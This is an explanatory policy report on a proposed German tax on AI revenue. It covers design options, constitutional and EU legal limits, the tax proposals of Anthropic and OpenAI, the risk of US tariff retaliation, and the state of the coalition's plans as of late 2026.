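A tax on all software that contains AI would remove the need to split an office program's price between AI and other features, but most software companies might eventually owe it. Cornelißen expects almost every program to contain a model within a few years and predicts a permanent dispute over which programs count as AI software. At a rate of 3 percent, the tax on an accounting program that costs 1,000 euros a year would be 30 euros if the program sorted receipts with a model, and nothing if it used rules written by a programmer, even if customers could not tell the difference. Lawmakers could limit the tax to programs in which AI is essential, but officials would then have to decide whether it is essential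 to each product.

The law must also define where the revenue arises. The dpa-AFX report *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* described a tax on AI revenue in Germany. If a Munich company buys 10,000 subscriptions and 6,000 of the users work abroad, Germany could count the revenue from all the subscriptions or only from the 4,000 used in Germany. Lawmakers could adopt the rule for value-added tax (VAT), which generally assigns a service to the country where the business customer is based.

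### Counting tokens

Germany could tax the use of AI instead of sales. Whoever runs a language model would pay a fixed amount for each token it processes. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and many vendors already charge business customers by the million tokens. In principle, the tax would cover an insurer that runs its own model. It would also apply only once to each use, however many companies resold the result.

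However, a fixed tax per token would be heaviest, relative to price, on cheap models, although Wildberger was concerned about extremely high revenue. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add 1 percent to the cost of an advanced model priced at 10 euros per million, but 50 percent to the cost of a small model priced at 20 cents.

Tokens are also not a standard unit. One model might divide a letter into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, so a vendor could lower its tax by changing how its model splits text. Officials cannot easily check how many tokens a company processes on its own computers or on a subsidiary's computers in Poland.

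### Taxing only large foreign providers

A tax on a few large foreign vendors would be the easiest to administer, and a high enough threshold would exempt Mistral. But "foreign" is hard to define. A US group may sell through an Irish company or a German subsidiary, and a founder from Berlin may register a company in Delaware. A US vendor could also reduce its taxable revenue by selling through an independent German reseller. If the reseller buys access for 80 million euros and sells it on for 100 million, the tax would apply to only 80 million.

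A tax that singled out foreign companies would also invite a lawsuit. EU law protects companies based in other member states, including the Irish subsidiaries of US groups, from discrimination. A tax on all companies above a high threshold would have much the same effect without mentioning nationality.

### What a 3 percent tax would cost

Wildberger did not name a rate. At an illustrative rate of 3 percent, an AI vendor with sales of 100 million euros would owe 3 million. If it had a profit margin of 30 percent, the tax would take 10 percent of its profit. If it made a loss of 20 million, the tax would increase that loss to 23 million.

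If a profitable German vendor could deduct the tax as a business expense, the state would gain a net 2.1 million instead of 3 million. The vendor's taxable profit would fall from 30 million to 27 million, so at a profit tax rate of 30 percent it would pay 0.9 million less profit tax.

Suppose a software firm buys all of this vendor's AI for 100 million euros and uses it to build a product, which it sells for 150 million. A competitor makes the same product with its own model and also sells it for 150 million.

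| Tax at 3% (million euros) | Vendor and software firm together | One integrated company |
|---|---|---|
| Only sales of models and access | 3.0 | 0 |
| All sales of software with AI | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| All sales, with credit for tax already paid | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the second row, the vendor owes 3 million and the software firm owes 4.5 million, so the state taxes the AI twice, as in the earlier legal research example. The integrated company has an advantage of 3 million in both of the first two rows. That would give software firms a reason to merge with a model vendor, and vendors a reason to move into their customers' business. The tax could therefore strengthen the large technology companies whose market power Wildberger criticised in November.

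A credit solves this problem. The software firm would subtract the 3 million the vendor had paid and owe only 1.5 million. But the firm would need proof that the vendor had paid, which may be hard to get from a foreign company. The tax would also look more like VAT.

### Taxing wages and profits together

A value-added levy, charged on wages and profit, avoids the need to define AI. For example, two firms might each create 70 million euros of value a year, firm A with many employees and a small profit, and firm B with few employees and a large profit. Employers now pay about 21 percent of wages in social contributions, half of the 42 percent total. Leaving aside the income ceilings, a levy of 10.5 percent on wages and profit would raise the same amount from the two firms together as employers' contributions do now.

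| Million euros | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Profit | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Employer contributions, 21% of wages | 12.6 | 2.1 | 14.7 |
| Levy, 10.5% of wages and profit | 7.35 | 7.35 | 14.7 |
| Graduated levy, 7% for A and 14% for B | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

Under the flat levy, firm A pays 5.25 million less than today and firm B pays 5.25 million more. The last row shows how Cornelißen's graduated levy could work, using two invented rates because Cornelißen doesn't give any. The exemption for small firms would shrink gradually as a firm grew, so that no firm faced a sudden jump in its bill.

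The flat levy would weaken the incentive to automate but not remove it. Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns 50,000 euros with software that costs 30,000. Today it saves 10,500 euros in employer contributions, on top of the 20,000-euro difference between the wage and the cost of the software. Under the levy, its wages would fall by 50,000 euros and its profit would rise by 20,000, so its value added would fall by 30,000 and it would pay 3,150 euros less in levy.

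The 30,000 euros become part of the software vendor's value added. Cornelißen counts on this to make up for exempting small firms, but it works only if the vendor creates the value in Germany. If the software comes from California, the German levy applies to neither the wage nor the value added that replaced it. A revenue tax would at least apply to the vendor's German sales.

The levy could also discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs 1 million euros, lasts ten years and earns 50,000 euros a year after depreciation, the yearly share of its purchase price. The levy would take 5,250 euros of that profit, while contributions on wages take none. Lawmakers could also count depreciation as value added to stop companies from using write-offs to reduce the amount subject to the levy, but the levy would then rise to 15,750 euros, almost a third of the profit.

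Profit shifting would mainly help companies like firm B. If B paid a licence fee of 40 million euros a year to a sister company in Ireland, its German value added would fall from 70 million to 30 million euros, and its flat levy from 7.35 million to 3.15 million. Firm A could not move its 60 million in wages as easily.

Cornelißen's plan to average profits over several years would not help against a fee that B pays every year. Measuring the whole corporate group would keep B's rate at 14 percent, because B would still count as a company with high profits and few staff. But 14 percent of 30 million is only 4.2 million, less than half of the original 9.8 million. To recover the rest, Germany would have to charge the Irish company's profit, which German tax treaties would make difficult.

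### Which taxes does the constitution allow?

Article 106 of the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland*) lists kinds of tax and divides their revenue among the federal government, the Länder and the municipalities. Its first paragraph gives the federal government the revenue from customs duties, most consumption taxes, motor vehicle tax and a surcharge on income and corporation tax, among others. According to a list by the Bundestag's research service, the federal parliament may also legislate on income tax, corporation tax and turnover taxes such as today's VAT.

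From 2011, Germany charged operators of nuclear power plants for the fuel they used and called this a consumption tax. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 April 2017, 2 BvL 6/13* (2017) found that the tax did not fit that category and declared the law void because parliament had no power to pass it. *Das Scheitern der Kernbrennstoffsteuer* (2017) ("The failure of the nuclear fuel tax") put the amount the federal government had to repay at about 6.3 billion euros.

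Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interprets the kinds of tax listed in the constitution broadly and lets parliament invent new taxes within them. Parliament can't invent a tax outside the list, because the constitution doesn't specify who would receive the revenue. The full German text of the decision (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2017) mentions past consumption taxes on salt, vinegar, playing cards and light bulbs. It also makes clear that a tax may apply to very few payers. Four energy companies ran all the nuclear plants when the nuclear fuel tax began, so a tax on a handful of AI vendors would not fail for that reason alone.

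A consumption tax has to be aimed at people who spend their private income. A company usually pays the tax, but parliament must intend its customers to bear the cost. The tax on nuclear fuel failed this test because the fuel is purely a means of production.

Both households and companies buy AI, as they do electricity. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepts consumption taxes on goods that companies use in production, as long as the companies can in principle pass the tax on in their prices. A tax on chatbots for the general public therefore has a better chance of being lawful than one on AI systems sold only to factories. It is uncertain whether an online service counts as a consumer good, since the traditional definition refers to goods that people soon use up.

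Wildberger's reason for the tax also makes it harder to defend as a consumption tax. The court considers parliament's aims as well as the wording of the law, and a tax meant to take a share of AI companies' large earnings is constitutionally a business tax, even if the companies later raise their prices. To defend a consumption tax, the government would have to say that customers should bear it. Bitkom had objected to digital levies because they would raise customers' prices.

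Parliament could try to pass the tax as a turnover tax instead. This has some precedent, since Germany taxed gross sales at every stage of production until the end of 1967, much as in the second row of the table with the software firm. But turnover tax is also meant to fall on consumers, and the Bundesrat would have to agree because the federal government shares the revenue with the Länder and municipalities.

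Two of the judges in the nuclear case, Peter Huber and Peter Müller, thought that parliament may create a tax that Article 106 does not list if the Bundesrat consents, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary. They agreed that the nuclear fuel tax was void, because the Bundesrat had not consented to it. Under their minority view, an AI tax would need only an ordinary law and a majority in both chambers.

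The majority was concerned about the Länder's revenue. Companies deduct a new business tax from their profit, which can reduce the revenue from older taxes that the Länder and municipalities share. The German AI vendor in the earlier example would pay 0.9 million euros less in profit tax, and the Länder and municipalities would lose more than half of that. If the federal government kept all 3 million euros from the AI tax, it would gain partly at their expense.

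The court's decision came more than six years after the nuclear fuel tax began. If an AI tax raised 500 million euros a year and the court struck it down after six years, the government might have to refund 3 billion euros that it had already spent on retraining. A constitutional amendment would remove this risk, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

### A surcharge or a special levy

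The Bundestag's research service examined other options, including a surcharge on corporation tax, when the coalition was considering the platform levy in 2025. According to its paper *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (2025), the federal government would receive all the revenue and would not need the Bundesrat's consent. However, it may levy the surcharge only if it has an additional financial need connected with a particular federal task, and it may not continue the surcharge once that need has clearly ended.

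Wildberger's plan to help workers through a transition could meet these conditions, provided the federal government carried out the retraining. The surcharge must stay small relative to the tax it supplements. The research service cites legal scholars who consider rates between 5.5 and 10 percent of the tax permissible. The existing solidarity surcharge already takes 5.5 percent of corporation tax, which may leave little room for another surcharge.

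If corporation tax raises 40 billion euros a year, a further surcharge of 3 percent of the tax would bring in 1.2 billion, enough to train 60,000 people at 20,000 euros each. A company with 30 million euros in profit would pay 4.5 million in corporation tax at 15 percent, and the surcharge would add 135,000 euros.

But this surcharge, the legally safest way to raise the money, would miss many of the companies Wildberger seems to have had in mind, because it wouldn't reach a US vendor that has no taxable profit in Germany. It would also hit profitable companies outside the AI industry, such as a bakery chain. Limiting it to AI companies would bring back the problem of defining them, and parliament would have to justify treating them differently from other companies.

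He would not need a special levy to reserve the money for the labour market. Parliament may earmark tax revenue for a purpose as long as most of the state's income remains free for other uses. A special levy has to meet stricter conditions, which the research service takes from the Constitutional Court's rulings:

- Parliament must have an aim beyond raising money.
- The payers must form a homogeneous group that is clearly distinct from everyone else.
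- The group must already have a special responsibility for the task and be closer to it than other taxpayers.
- The group must benefit from the spending, at least indirectly.
- Parliament must record the levy fully in the budget and regularly check whether it is still justified.

In 2003, the court allowed a levy on care providers to fund the training of geriatric nurses. The providers benefited because they needed those nurses. An AI vendor in San Francisco gains very little when a German office clerk retrains as an electrician. The companies that cut the jobs are more closely connected to the job losses than the vendor is, and the whole country has an interest in low unemployment. A special levy on AI vendors for retraining would therefore probably fail in court. It would have a somewhat better chance if the money paid for teaching people to use AI, but Wildberger wanted to retrain them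 for skilled trades and care work.

Renaming the charge would not help, because the court judges a charge by how it works. The same test applies to a value-added levy. As a tax, the levy most resembles the municipal trade tax, which in some places included a charge on total wages until 1979. Haufe's text of Article 106 assigns the trade tax to the municipalities, so the money would not go to social insurance.

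Parliament could instead treat the levy as a social contribution. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1987 that publishers and galleries can be required to help pay for freelance artists' social insurance, because they depend on the artists' work. An employer has a similar connection to its own staff, but the connection is weaker when most of the charge depends on profits the company makes with hardly any staff.

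### EU law and the Hungarian taxes

Article 401 of the EU's VAT Directive prevents member states from introducing a second tax that works like VAT. In the leading case on revenue taxes, *Vodafone Magyarorszag* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Hungarian tax on telecoms companies' annual sales. The rate was zero on sales up to about 1.5 million euros, 4.5 percent on sales between 1.5 million and 15 million, and 6.5 percent on anything above that. A company with sales of 100 million euros would owe about 6.1 million.

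The court described four essential features of VAT. It applies generally to goods and services, it is proportional to the price, sellers charge it at every stage of production and distribution, and each business deducts the tax paid at earlier stages, so the final burden falls on the consumer. A tax that lacks even one of these features does not violate Article 401, and the Hungarian tax lacked the last two.

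A German tax on companies' total AI sales would resemble the Hungarian one and probably pass this test. The version with a credit for earlier tax would probably pass too, because a tax limited to AI does not apply generally to goods and services. A value-added levy on companies also has a precedent in the Italian regional tax on the value businesses produce, which the court accepted in 2006.

Vodafone also argued that the tax discriminated against foreign owners. Foreign-owned companies paid most of it, and Vodafone's Hungarian subsidiary belonged to a Dutch company. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument because foreign-owned companies paid the most only because they had the highest sales in the Hungarian market. It reached the same result for a tax on retailers, which rose from 0.1 to 2.5 percent of sales, as the Budapest Business Journal's *CJEU rules Hungary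 sectoral taxes compatible with EU rules* reported. In *Opinion Statement ECJ-TF 2/2020* (2020), the European tax advisers' federation CFE considered the Vodafone ruling especially important for digital services taxes.

Germany could therefore set a high threshold even if nearly all the companies above it were American, although Washington might retaliate. If the threshold were 500 million euros per company, a group with 900 million euros in German sales could divide them between two subsidiaries and owe nothing. Germany could prevent this by adding the subsidiaries' sales together. But in 2014, the court found that Hungary's tax on retailers, which combined the sales of linked companies and applied steeply rising rates, could discriminate indirectly against groups based in other member states. A single low rate above the threshold would reduce this risk.

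Enforcement against foreign vendors also has limits. Google Ireland challenged the formal duties under Hungary's advertising tax and the fines for ignoring them (WTS Global, 2020). The court accepted the duty to register but rejected the fines, which were far higher than those for companies already registered in Hungary. Germany could require a vendor in Dublin to register and report its sales, but the penalties would have to be proportionate.

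EU state-aid rules restrict selective advantages for companies. Bodoni (2020) reports in *Vodafone, Tesco Lose EU Court Clash With Hungary Over Taxes* that an adviser to the EU court had concluded that progressive tax rates did not break these rules. The judges did not decide this in Vodafone's case, because a company can't escape a tax by showing that someone else's exemption is illegal. In 2021, the court rejected the European Commission's objections to progressive revenue taxes in Poland and Hungary. A general threshold that spared small AI companies would therefore probably be lawful, but exempting only German ones would be much riskier.

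How the revenue is spent can also make the tax vulnerable under EU state aid law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a tax becomes part of an aid measure if the law reserves the revenue for that aid and the amount raised directly affects the amount of aid. If the government then pays the aid without approval, it must in principle refund the tax. Courses for unemployed people would not normally count as aid to companies, but training grants for selected employers might. Germany could avoid this risk by paying the revenue into the general budget and funding the courses separately.

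### Tax treaties

Germany's tax treaties contain the fixed-place-of-business rule, which protects many foreign vendors from German profit tax. But the treaties mainly cover taxes on income and wealth, so a tax on sales usually falls outside them.

Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU court, described Hungary's telecoms tax as a special direct income tax based on turnover, according to VATupdate. That description helped Hungary under the VAT rules, but a US vendor could use it to argue that a German AI tax is an income tax and that the treaty therefore protects the vendor. The argument would be plausible, although the description would not bind German courts.

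A modest tax on private chatbot subscriptions, which vendors openly passed on to customers, would have the best chance of avoiding all these objections. It would target consumers, as the German constitution requires of a consumption tax, be too narrow to count as a second VAT, and look much less like an income tax. But companies that replace staff with AI would pay none of it, and at 3 percent, 10 million subscriptions costing 20 euros a month would raise only 72 million euros a year, enough to retrain 3,600 people at 20,000 euros each.

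## How did US AI companies and the US government respond?

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or the trade groups that represent US companies in Germany responded directly to Wildberger or Prien. Anthropic and OpenAI had already discussed AI taxes, mostly for the United States. The US government had for years threatened tariffs on countries that tax American digital companies.

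### Anthropic's token tax and later caution

Seventeen months before Wildberger's proposal, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, suggested a tax much like it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on an interview with Amodei, calls it a "token tax", though it would apply to revenue and not to each token. Each time someone uses a model and the vendor earns money, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," Amodei added.

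Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. A 3 percent tax would raise $1 trillion in a single year only if vendors' sales reached about $33 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Axios's figure is more plausible as a total over many years, and it doesn't show what such a tax would raise today.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a collection of ideas from outside economists and policy specialists. Two of them resemble Wildberger's plan to pay for retraining. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a US programme for workers displaced by automation that could start at about 700 million dollars a year. If the programme had to grow, a tax on the AI revenue of companies with a very high market value could help pay for it. Raising 700 million dollars at Amodei's rate of 3 percent would require about 23 billion dollars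 in taxable revenue. The think tank American Compass wants to pay employers 10,000 dollars a year to create formal trainee positions, and Anthropic suggested that taxes on AI use might also fund this.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) says that taxes on tokens or computing power "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profit. It adds that the ideas are not necessarily Anthropic's positions.

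In a January 2026 essay, Amodei turned from taxing revenue to taxing profits. Fortune (2026) reported that he favoured a progressive tax, either a general one or one aimed at the very large profits he expected AI companies to make. He warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". A profit tax would have cost Anthropic nothing at first because, according to Fortune, it and most other companies that only build models were still losing a lot of money.

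Anthropic set out its own framework for US policy in June, with different measures for three levels of unemployment. It mentions levies on AI use, based on tokens, computing power or revenue, only for the highest level, at which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks (Anthropic, 2026). Even there, the company lists them as candidates and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. Wildberger wanted to raise the money much earlier, to prevent long-term unemployment.

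The framework's lowest level, for unemployment of about 5 percent, includes help for workers. Anthropic recommends training grants and tax credits for companies that move employees into substantially different jobs, but does not tie either to an AI tax. It calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, but says shorter courses connected to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. If the same is true in Germany, the success of Wildberger's plan would depend as much on who runs the courses as on how they are funded. Anthropic also suggests topping up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job, though it notes that studies of such schemes were less encouraging in Germany and Canada than in the US.

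Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the framework. He writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could finance a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets). Anthropic also committed 200 million dollars, which Fortune (2026) reported would go to research on public policies the company considers promising.

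Anthropic's position in June was weaker than Amodei's earlier remark about a 3 percent token tax, but this is not a clear reversal. Amodei had suggested the tax in an interview, not as company policy, and as one possible answer if his worst fears came true.

### OpenAI's plan to tax capital

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants governments to rely less on taxing work and more on taxing capital. In a 13-page paper published on 6 April 2026, it suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns". It also proposed exploring "taxes related to automated labor", according to *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026).

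None of these is clearly a tax on AI revenue. If "returns" means profits, a tax on sustained AI-driven returns would resemble the excess-profits tax that Jirmann prefers. The tax on automated labour is closer to Hauser's idea. It might fall on the companies that replace their staff rather than on OpenAI, although OpenAI could then lose some of them as customers.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the paper, says the shift is meant to keep public programmes funded as income from work changes, a concern the SPD's parliamentary group also had. On its website, OpenAI calls its proposals exploratory, not final recommendations. By June it had received more than 400 responses, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

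OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund, which would invest on behalf of citizens and give them a share in the growth from AI. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering offering the US government a stake in the company, according to ntv's *Bericht* (2026). President Trump had suggested that the government own part of AI companies to benefit from their profits.

A bill in the US Congress would charge an excise tax on AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elderly care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). An excise tax is a tax on a particular product, such as petrol or cigarettes. The bill is meant to create jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Like Wildberger's plan, it relies on care work to employ some of the people AI displaces.

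German media also took up the idea. On 4 December, ai-monitor's *#tokensteuer #whynot* (2026) linked to an ntv article headlined "Even tech bosses demand tax on AI tokens". The headline does not name the bosses or the country that would collect the tax.

### Which country would get the money

A tax collected in the United States gives Germany no money for retraining. Suppose German customers pay a US vendor 1 billion euros a year, and the US government taxes the vendor's worldwide revenue at 3 percent. It would collect 30 million euros on those sales, enough to retrain 1,500 people at 20,000 euros each. Germany would receive none of it, even if the jobs disappeared in Frankfurt. A company can therefore support an AI tax in the United States without accepting one in Germany.

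| Proposal | What it would tax | Who would collect it | Does it cover a tax where the customer lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Revenue from the use of models | "The government", apparently that of the US | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Several options, including tokens, computing power and AI revenue | Mainly US governments | Yes, in one outside proposal for business taxes |
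| OpenAI, April 2026 | Capital gains, corporate income, AI-driven returns, automated labour | The US | Not mentioned in the company's summary |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Capital gains, consumption, AI use, the digital sector | The US | Not for customers abroad |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "Relevant companies" or capital gains | Mainly the US | Not mentioned |

The exception in Anthropic's October paper is a proposal by the tax specialist David Gamage to divide business taxes according to where a company's customers are. He would also treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company, so that moving profits to a low-tax country would no longer lower its taxes. For example, if a group earned 10 billion euros in profit worldwide and made 8 percent of its sales in Germany, Germany could tax 800 million euros of that profit and, at a rate of 30 percent, receive 240 million. The paper is mostly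 about American policy, and Germany would probably have to change its tax treaties before applying such a rule to US vendors.

Anthropic wrote that its June framework starts with the US because the company is headquartered there and Americans use Claude more than people in any other country. It intends the principles to be global, but says the right policies for a country depend partly on where models are developed. That leaves open what a country should do if it uses many models but develops few, which is the situation that worries Wildberger. In his June essay, Amodei says he wants democracies to coordinate their economic support for people who lose work, but he does not propose sharing tax revenue.

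OpenAI's summary includes one clearly international idea, a network of institutes that would share information about AI risks. According to Angelo, OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would give all US citizens a stake in AI growth. German subscribers would add to the profits of the companies in the fund, but the fund's payments would go to Americans.

Others have argued for taxing AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend a surcharge that vendors collect at the point of sale whenever a customer uses a model. They see an advantage in taxing value where customers use AI instead of where companies host the models. If a law firm in Munich used a model running in Virginia, Germany would receive the surcharge, whereas a tax on the data centre would go to a government in the US.

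Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise treats digital services taxes on AI sold to consumers as consumption taxes. It argues that governments can build them into existing consumption taxes without discouraging companies from investing in AI. Germany already charges value-added tax on private subscriptions to foreign chatbots, so the vendors have a way to report sales and pay tax there. The argument is weaker for a tax on AI that companies buy, because such a tax would raise their production costs.

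If both countries introduced a tax, vendors could pay twice on the same revenue. A US tax on worldwide revenue and a German tax on German sales, each at 3 percent, would together take 60 million euros from the 1 billion in the example. The two governments could avoid this if each taxed only its own customers, or if the US let companies subtract the German tax from their US tax bill. This problem rarely arises in American proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a digital services tax as separate options for local, state and federal governments in the US.

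### US threats against digital taxes

The US government has opposed foreign taxes on digital revenue since 2019. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US trade representative, the country's chief trade negotiator, to investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs to those that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce.

France's tax on digital revenue was the first major case. In December 2019, the US trade representative concluded that the 3 percent tax discriminated against American companies, and criticised it for taxing revenue rather than income. The US announced 25 percent tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them before they took effect. In 2021 it announced and immediately suspended tariffs on goods from six more countries, including Austria, Italy and Spain.

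Trump revived the dispute in his second term. On 21 February 2025, he told the trade representative to consider reopening the old investigations. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and two days later Canada announced it would abolish the tax. In August he threatened to impose substantial extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules, and to limit their access to American chips.

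That December, the trade representative's office named the German companies SAP, Siemens and DHL, along with France's Mistral, among European companies that benefit from access to the US market. It threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services if the EU continued what the office called discrimination against American providers.

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law Trump had used to impose many of his tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The case did not concern Section 301. The same day, trade representative Jamieson Greer said he expected new Section 301 investigations to cover digital services taxes, among other subjects.

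Governments do not always give in to such pressure. Britain kept its 2 percent digital tax when it agreed a trade deal with the US in May 2025, and Austria kept its 5 percent tax on online advertising that year. Canada was in a weaker position because it sends about three quarters of its exports to the US.

### Would an AI revenue tax be a target?

Wildberger's proposed tax would plausibly meet the same objections as the French one. It would apply to revenue, and if the threshold were high enough to exempt Mistral, nearly all the companies paying it would be American. The EU's highest court accepted such thresholds in the Hungarian cases, but its rulings do not bind the US trade representative.

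In early December, the Greens proposed a tax that would be even easier for the US to attack. They want an AI tax on international technology companies and would spend the revenue on education or social insurance, according to *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026). This would keep the money in Germany, unlike the EU tax they had supported earlier. But if the law itself named foreign companies, the US would hardly need to prove discrimination.

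A value-added levy on every company in Germany, or a surcharge on corporation tax, would be harder to present as an attack on American companies. Either could still draw US objections, since Trump has also complained about Europe's value-added taxes, which apply to domestic and foreign products alike.

The EU's trade commitments leave more room for an AI revenue tax than Trump's threats do. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the US promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU agreed not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge large websites for carrying their traffic, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. An AI revenue tax is neither a network usage fee nor a customs duty, and the statement does not mention digital services taxes. The US could still call the tax an unjustified barrier, and the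 EU could reply that it had never promised to give up taxing digital revenue.

The cost of retaliation would depend on the method the US chose. In the 2021 cases, the US trade representative aimed to collect roughly as much in tariffs as the other country took from American companies. If Germany raised 150 million euros from AI sales of 5 billion, a 25 percent tariff on German goods worth 600 million would collect the same amount. Germany exported goods worth about 160 billion euros to the US in 2024, so a general tariff increase of one percentage point would come to 1.6 billion euros, more than ten times the revenue from the tax. American importers would pay the tariff at the border, but German manufacturers might have to cut their prices to keep their customers. Restrictions on chips would also hurt Wildberger's plan to build more AI in Germany.

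The Tagesspiegel had asked Wildberger about the risk of US tariffs, and he left the question open. Reiche had cited the trade talks as an argument against Weimer's levy in 2025, but in autumn 2026 her reported reason for opposing an AI tax was timing. It is unclear whether fear of tariffs influenced Merz.

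## Did the idea become government policy?

Wildberger's proposed tax had not become government policy by 6 December 2026. At the end of October, the coalition had no concrete plans for one, according to SecurityDog, and it was still debating the idea when Jirmann and Hauser argued about it on 21 November. Three days later, Wildberger put the tax off to the longer term. A cabinet decision in the next twelve days would have been a sudden reversal, especially as Merz opposed the idea.

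Klingbeil wants the proposals examined, which is the furthest the idea is known to have got inside the government. It is unclear whether his ministry has started doing so. The Greens, who are in opposition, called for an AI tax in early December, but governing parties in Germany normally vote down opposition motions, even ones that some of their own members like.

### The budget, the tax bill and the welfare commissions

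Wildberger made his proposal too late for the government to include the tax in its first draft of the 2027 budget, which the cabinet would normally adopt in summer 2026. The Bundestag can change the budget in the autumn, but it is unclear whether anyone tried to add revenue from an AI tax. The 2028 draft, normally due in summer 2027, is the first that could include the tax from the start.

Klingbeil's income tax bill also predates the interview, by more than five weeks. The Bundestag's finance committee could add a new tax to the bill, but only with votes from the Union, and both sides would risk reopening a compromise that took them months to reach.

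A value-added levy would help finance pensions and health insurance, so it would fit better into the work of the expert commissions that advise the government on those systems. It is unclear whether any of these commissions has considered such a levy, or whether a party conference has voted on an AI tax. A party resolution would put pressure on ministers but would not bind the government.

### The platform levy

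In its 2025 agreement, the coalition promised to examine a levy on online platforms that use media content, with the proceeds going to the German media industry. The promise appears in the chapter on media diversity, according to *Die Digitalabgabe* (Trautvetter, 2025), a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD. Trautvetter notes that the agreement otherwise contains little on taxing large digital companies, apart from a commitment to the global minimum tax.

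Weimer, the minister of state for culture, took up the promise in an interview shortly before Merz's first trip to the United States as chancellor. He named a rate of 10 percent but left open whether it would be an earmarked media levy, a tax on digital advertising like Austria's, or a broader digital tax like those in other countries.

The levy soon had revenue estimates, unlike Wildberger's tax. Austria collects about 100 million euros a year from its 5 percent tax on online advertising. Based on this, Trautvetter estimated that a German levy would raise a little under 1 billion euros at the same rate, or almost 2 billion at Weimer's 10 percent. The higher figure looks optimistic, because German digital advertising revenue was about 14 billion euros in 2024, according to the study, and 10 percent of that is only 1.4 billion.

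Even so, the levy would greatly increase what Germany receives from these companies. In Trautvetter's example, a platform with 100 euros in revenue and 50 euros in profit pays about 15 euros in tax, of which Germany gets about 3. A 10 percent levy would raise Germany's share to 13 euros.

Most of the money would come from Google, Meta and Amazon. Trautvetter points out that a levy on advertising would not affect cloud services or Microsoft's other digital services. It would therefore not cover most of what companies now earn from AI, such as subscriptions and fees for access to models.

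In spring 2026 the CSU was still blocking any digital tax or levy. On 24 November Unternehmen-Heute described the levy as a measure the coalition had agreed to examine. A year and a half after the coalition agreement, there was still no bill.

Weimer got further with a different measure. In May 2026 the cabinet adopted his bill requiring larger streaming services to invest 8 percent of their annual net revenue in European films and series, and sent it to the Bundestag. The rule would also apply to broadcasters with their own on-demand services, according to the Bundestag's *Investitionsabgabe für Streamingdienste und TV-Sender* (2026). The companies would invest the money themselves rather than pay it to the state.

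Neither Weimer nor Wildberger is responsible for tax, but Weimer could put forward this bill because it belongs to media policy. Wildberger could not do the same to raise money for the labour market, because a special levy on AI vendors for that purpose would probably fail in court.

The European Commission then raised concerns about the streaming bill. *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (Rudl, 2026) reported in September that the Commission suspected Germany of wanting to strengthen its own film industry more than Europe's cultural diversity. The Commission also thought Germany had given too little evidence for the size of the obligation, although Germany had cited several market studies.

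### The data-centre rule

On 2 July 2026, the coalition committee decided to change how municipalities share the trade tax from data centres. The new formula is in Klingbeil's income tax bill, which the Bundestag scheduled for a first reading on 8 October, fourteen weeks after the decision. If the committee approved an AI tax in mid-January 2027, the same pace would lead to a first reading in late April. It would probably take longer, because officials would first have to define the new tax.

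Cornelißen says the rule only redistributes the tax. The rule does leave the company's total taxable profit unchanged, but the company's bill can still change, because the trade tax is 3.5 percent of profit multiplied by a percentage that each municipality sets.

In the earlier example of the data-centre company, the town's share of the tax base rises from 10 to 91 percent. The table is based on a hypothetical profit of 10 million euros and local percentages of 490 in the city with the head office and 300 in the town. It excludes allowances.

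| Trade tax (euros) | Today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| City with the head office | 1,543,500 | 154,350 |
| Town with the data centre | 105,000 | 955,500 |
| Total | 1,648,500 | 1,109,850 |

The town gains about 850,000 euros, but the city loses almost 1.4 million, and the company saves the difference. If the town had the higher rate, the company would pay more than it does today. The rule therefore isn't designed to raise money, and it may cost municipalities money overall when data centres are in places with low rates.

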